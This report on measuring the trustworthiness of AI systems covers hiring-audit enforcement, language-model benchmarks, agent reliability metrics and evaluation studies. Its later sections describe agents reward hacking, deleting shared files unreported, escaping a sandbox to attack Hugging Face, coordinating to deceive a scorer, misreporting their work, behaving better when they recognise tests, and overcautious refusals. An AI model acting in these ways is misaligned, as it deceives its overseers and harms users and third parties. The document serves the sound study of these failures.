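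The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

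The difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by borderline judgements alone, even though possible cases are not proven violations. Relying on complaints was also a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that the employer uses a tool, and they would normally learn that from the notice. An employer that posts neither the audit nor the notice is therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. The fines added little incentive, at no more than $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

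Because so few employers published a bias audit, New York's experience is much better evidence about how to write and enforce the duty than it is against audits themselves. Legislators could learn more from the same audit by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, so that failing to do so would itself be a violation. The department could also check a random sample of employers each year instead of waiting for complaints.

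The EU's AI Act shares some of this weakness, because a provider may decide that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. But the provider must document that decision and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can demand the documentation. An investigator would have a list of exempted systems to start from, which the students in New York did not have.

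## The criteria applied to language models and agents (from 2022)

European and American rules on lending and hiring are mostly written for systems that give each person a score or a decision. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, produces text. If a bank uses one to draft a rejection letter, thousands of different letters would be acceptable, so the share of correct outputs means little until someone decides what makes a letter correct.

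Measures of the other properties are also hard to apply to language models. A false positive rate requires yes-or-no predictions and later outcomes to compare them with. The size of a change to a photograph can be measured in pixel values, but there is no natural way to measure how much a question has been reworded. Evaluators can restrict the model to multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but unlike most real use. They can also let it write freely and have people or a second model grade the text, but then the grader's mistakes affect the result.

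The criteria are harder to apply to agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running code or issuing refunds, often over many steps. An agent can reach the right result by forbidden means, and its failures range in severity from a misplaced comma to a deleted database.

### Several scores in place of one

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022) made the first large attempt to score language models on several properties at once, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, usually called HELM. They tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news, and reported accuracy beside six other measures:

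- Calibration compares the model's stated probabilities with how often it is right.
- Robustness is its accuracy after small changes such as typing errors.
- Fairness is its accuracy after changes such as rewriting the text in African American English.
- Bias covers lopsided associations in the generated text, for example between occupations and one sex.
- Toxicity is the share of outputs that an automatic classifier rates as offensive.
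- Efficiency covers time and computing power.

Not every measure makes sense for every task, but HELM covered 98 of the 112 combinations. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were mostly correlated, partly because HELM measured robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered text. But on one set of questions about stories, a model's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the text was altered.

DecodingTrust, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), evaluated the trustworthiness of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It covered toxicity, stereotypes, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better on the standard tests, but it could do worse than GPT-3.5 when the instructions were designed to mislead it, possibly because it followed them more precisely.

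TrustLLM, by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), widened the comparison to 16 models and more than 30 datasets. The team named eight principles but scored models on only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. They left out transparency and accountability, which depend on the developer as much as on the model. More useful models were generally more trustworthy, but some were overcautious, and one version of Llama 2 refused more than half of a set of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. A safety requirement therefore needs to include a minimum for usefulness, just as a robustness requirement needs to include one for accuracy.

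These benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest because the models they compared are obsolete and developers can train on the public questions. Stanford has since published separate leaderboards for capabilities and safety. Newer evaluators often keep their questions secret. Gray Swan, a security company, does this for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of safety tests, to keep the questions out of training data. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US standards agency will also grade models on exclusive data. However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions. Many of the newer tests also examine what an agent does over a whole task instead of marking single answers.

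### Whether trust scores measure anything besides capability

If more capable models score better on nearly every trust benchmark, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in their paper of that name, and proposed a way to detect it:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
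2. Combine them into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component). It captured about three-quarters.
3. Rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

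where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. If one list is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1.

| Relation to capability | What the benchmarks measured |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Avoiding common misconceptions, knowledge of everyday moral judgements, how much people like a chatbot's answers, fixed sets of adversarial text |
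| Weak | Social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), calibration error |
| Negative | Not having knowledge useful for building weapons |

The choice of metric can move a property from one row to another. Calibration error was only weakly related to capability, but the Brier score, a common alternative, was closely related to it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.05. The second model scores far better, although both are perfectly calibrated.

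A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But improving its scores needs no separate effort, since they will probably rise anyway. Ren's team want safety researchers to work on properties that do not improve by themselves. The correlations also depend on which models are compared. Developers tend to give their most capable models the most safety training, and this alone could produce a positive correlation.

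Cheating by agents seems to be a property separate from capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its researchers infer that training methods matter a great deal, as well as ability.

### Training on preferences

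Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method most closely associated with better behaviour. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. One might reasonably expect this training to make a model more trustworthy in general.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They took open models of up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, trained them on a widely used set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and measured five properties before and after:

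| Property | Average change after preference training |
|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Little change |
| Privacy | 12% more leakage |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse |
| Stereotypes | 150% more bias |

These are relative changes, so a model that had agreed with 20% of stereotyped statements would agree with 50% after a 150% increase. One plausible reason for the increase is that people tend to prefer agreeable answers, and a model that has learned to agree will also agree with a stereotype. The people comparing answers were not asked to judge privacy or bias separately, so there was little reason to expect the training to improve either.

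The experiment is good evidence that preference training does not automatically improve every property. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are far larger and go through several kinds of training aimed at particular faults. Newer findings fit the general pattern, though they do not repeat the experiment. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions August research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere. Developers therefore have to rerun all their tests after each round of training, including those for properties the training was not meant to change.

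### Reliability: getting it right every time

A model's average score can also hide how much its results vary from one attempt to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics in all:

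| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Results, choice and order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Failing tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, telling successes from failures, Brier score |
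| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows |

For consistency of results, an agent attempts each task several times. If p is its success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B solves every task in four of its five attempts.

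| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 100% |
| Tasks solved every time | 80% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

A programmer who can check each result quickly might prefer B and run it again whenever it fails. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would be better off with A, because its staff could handle the two kinds of task that A can't do.

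Rabanser's team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required agents to browse the web and work with files. In a second set, they handled requests from simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

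Over those two years accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the browsing tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but the ability to tell their own successes from their failures did not improve on the browsing tasks, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

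The most common safety violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks. Partly for this reason, the researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a hard limit.

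The metrics depend partly on accuracy, although the researchers present them as independent of it. An agent's consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², where a is its average success rate, so at 97% accuracy it is at least 0.88. Very poor agents are also consistent, because they nearly always fail. This may be one reason smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although the researchers suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The overall score measures predictability with a Brier score, which improves when accuracy does. Some of the small measured gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

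Errors in the test can also distort the results. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and the team used only the other 26. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The researchers acknowledge other limits. The study used two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, and another language model judged the safety violations.

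Small error rates matter more when an agent works through a long task. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a task succeed is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete only slightly more than half of its tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. This calculation assumes that steps are independent, but in practice an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or build on it and make later steps worse. The calculation still shows why a requirement for an agent should apply to the whole task rather than to single answers.

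How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant but may be unacceptable when it works on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a supervised trial to real use.

### Agents that cheat

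Some agents cheat on a test by satisfying the automatic check while defeating the purpose of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan measures how often this happens across 25 scenarios and publishes the results for 20 models. Its tracker and Faisal's article on its launch in December 2026 give these rates:

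| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models means little. The difference between 4% and 50% is much too large to be due to chance. A low rate is also little evidence about other faults. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private tests to developers, which is a reason to want other laboratories to repeat the results.

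Cheating also undermines accuracy, since a benchmark normally counts a cheated pass as a success. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system to find hidden text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%. The other passes came from searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing software. Under the strictest of three prompts, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more often after a warning.

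An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from the same benchmark. The two figures come from different models and methods, and NIST warned that its tool could miss cases. Detection is difficult for any method that relies on a judge. If agents cheat in 2% of runs, and a judge catches 80% of the cheats but wrongly flags 3% of honest runs, then in 1,000 runs it would flag 16 cheats and about 29 honest runs. Nearly two-thirds of the runs it flagged would be honest. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the judge by planting loopholes in the tasks that leave a recognisable trace when an agent uses them. This makes detection reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

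Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In the UK institute's tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

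These rates mostly describe agents working alone, but companies increasingly use them in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and when it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record, in 70% of cases compared with 32%. A buyer who plans to run a team of agents therefore can't rely on a rate measured on single agents.

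### A release stopped by alignment tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, describes the model as better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission,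 sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, concluded that it was not reliable enough to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's summary in its title.

This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer rejecting a more capable model because of its other properties. Honest reporting and staying within an authorised task were full requirements here, because the model was rejected for failing them. OpenAI had prepared for such a decision. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

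The strictness of the requirement is harder to judge. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, notes that the Journal did not name the two evaluations the model had failed. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the limit, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently. The company was also under pressure after the summer's incidents, so the test results may not have been its only reason for scrapping the launch. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

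A test before release also covers only the version tested. Pu and colleagues review systems that keep changing their own instructions, memories and tools after release. In one experiment they describe, a system given tasks with faulty security certificates wrote itself a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean tasks. Operators of such systems would need to repeat the tests after every change and keep the tests out of the systems' reach.

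### When the model recognises the test

All this evidence depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed engine software to behave differently during emissions tests. A language model may also behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how researchers test AI.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have become much more capable since.

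A simple calculation shows what recognition can do to a result. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it believes the work is real and in 1% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

although its rate in real use is 10%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer would report that cheating had almost halved, and users would notice no difference.

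In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, trained the model o3 not to act covertly, and covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it did so. The researchers could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

The same doubt applies to the best result in Gray Swan's table. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could mean that the model rarely cheats anywhere, or that it often recognises the scenarios as tests and behaves better in them.

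Recognizing a test could also raise the measured rate of cheating. A model that treats a cybersecurity task as a puzzle may treat looking up the answer as harmless, and the UK institute found that models often described their cheating as allowed. Models might act more carefully on a customer's real network.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, but a better model may still notice the difference. Evidence from actual use is harder for a model to game. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors complete records of what the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning. A buyer could write a comparison of tests and real work into a contract: "The agent shall cheat in no more than 1% of test runs, and in no more than 1% of a random sample of real tasks that a person has checked each month." If the agent cheats much more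 often on real tasks than in test runs, the test no longer measures how it behaves at work.
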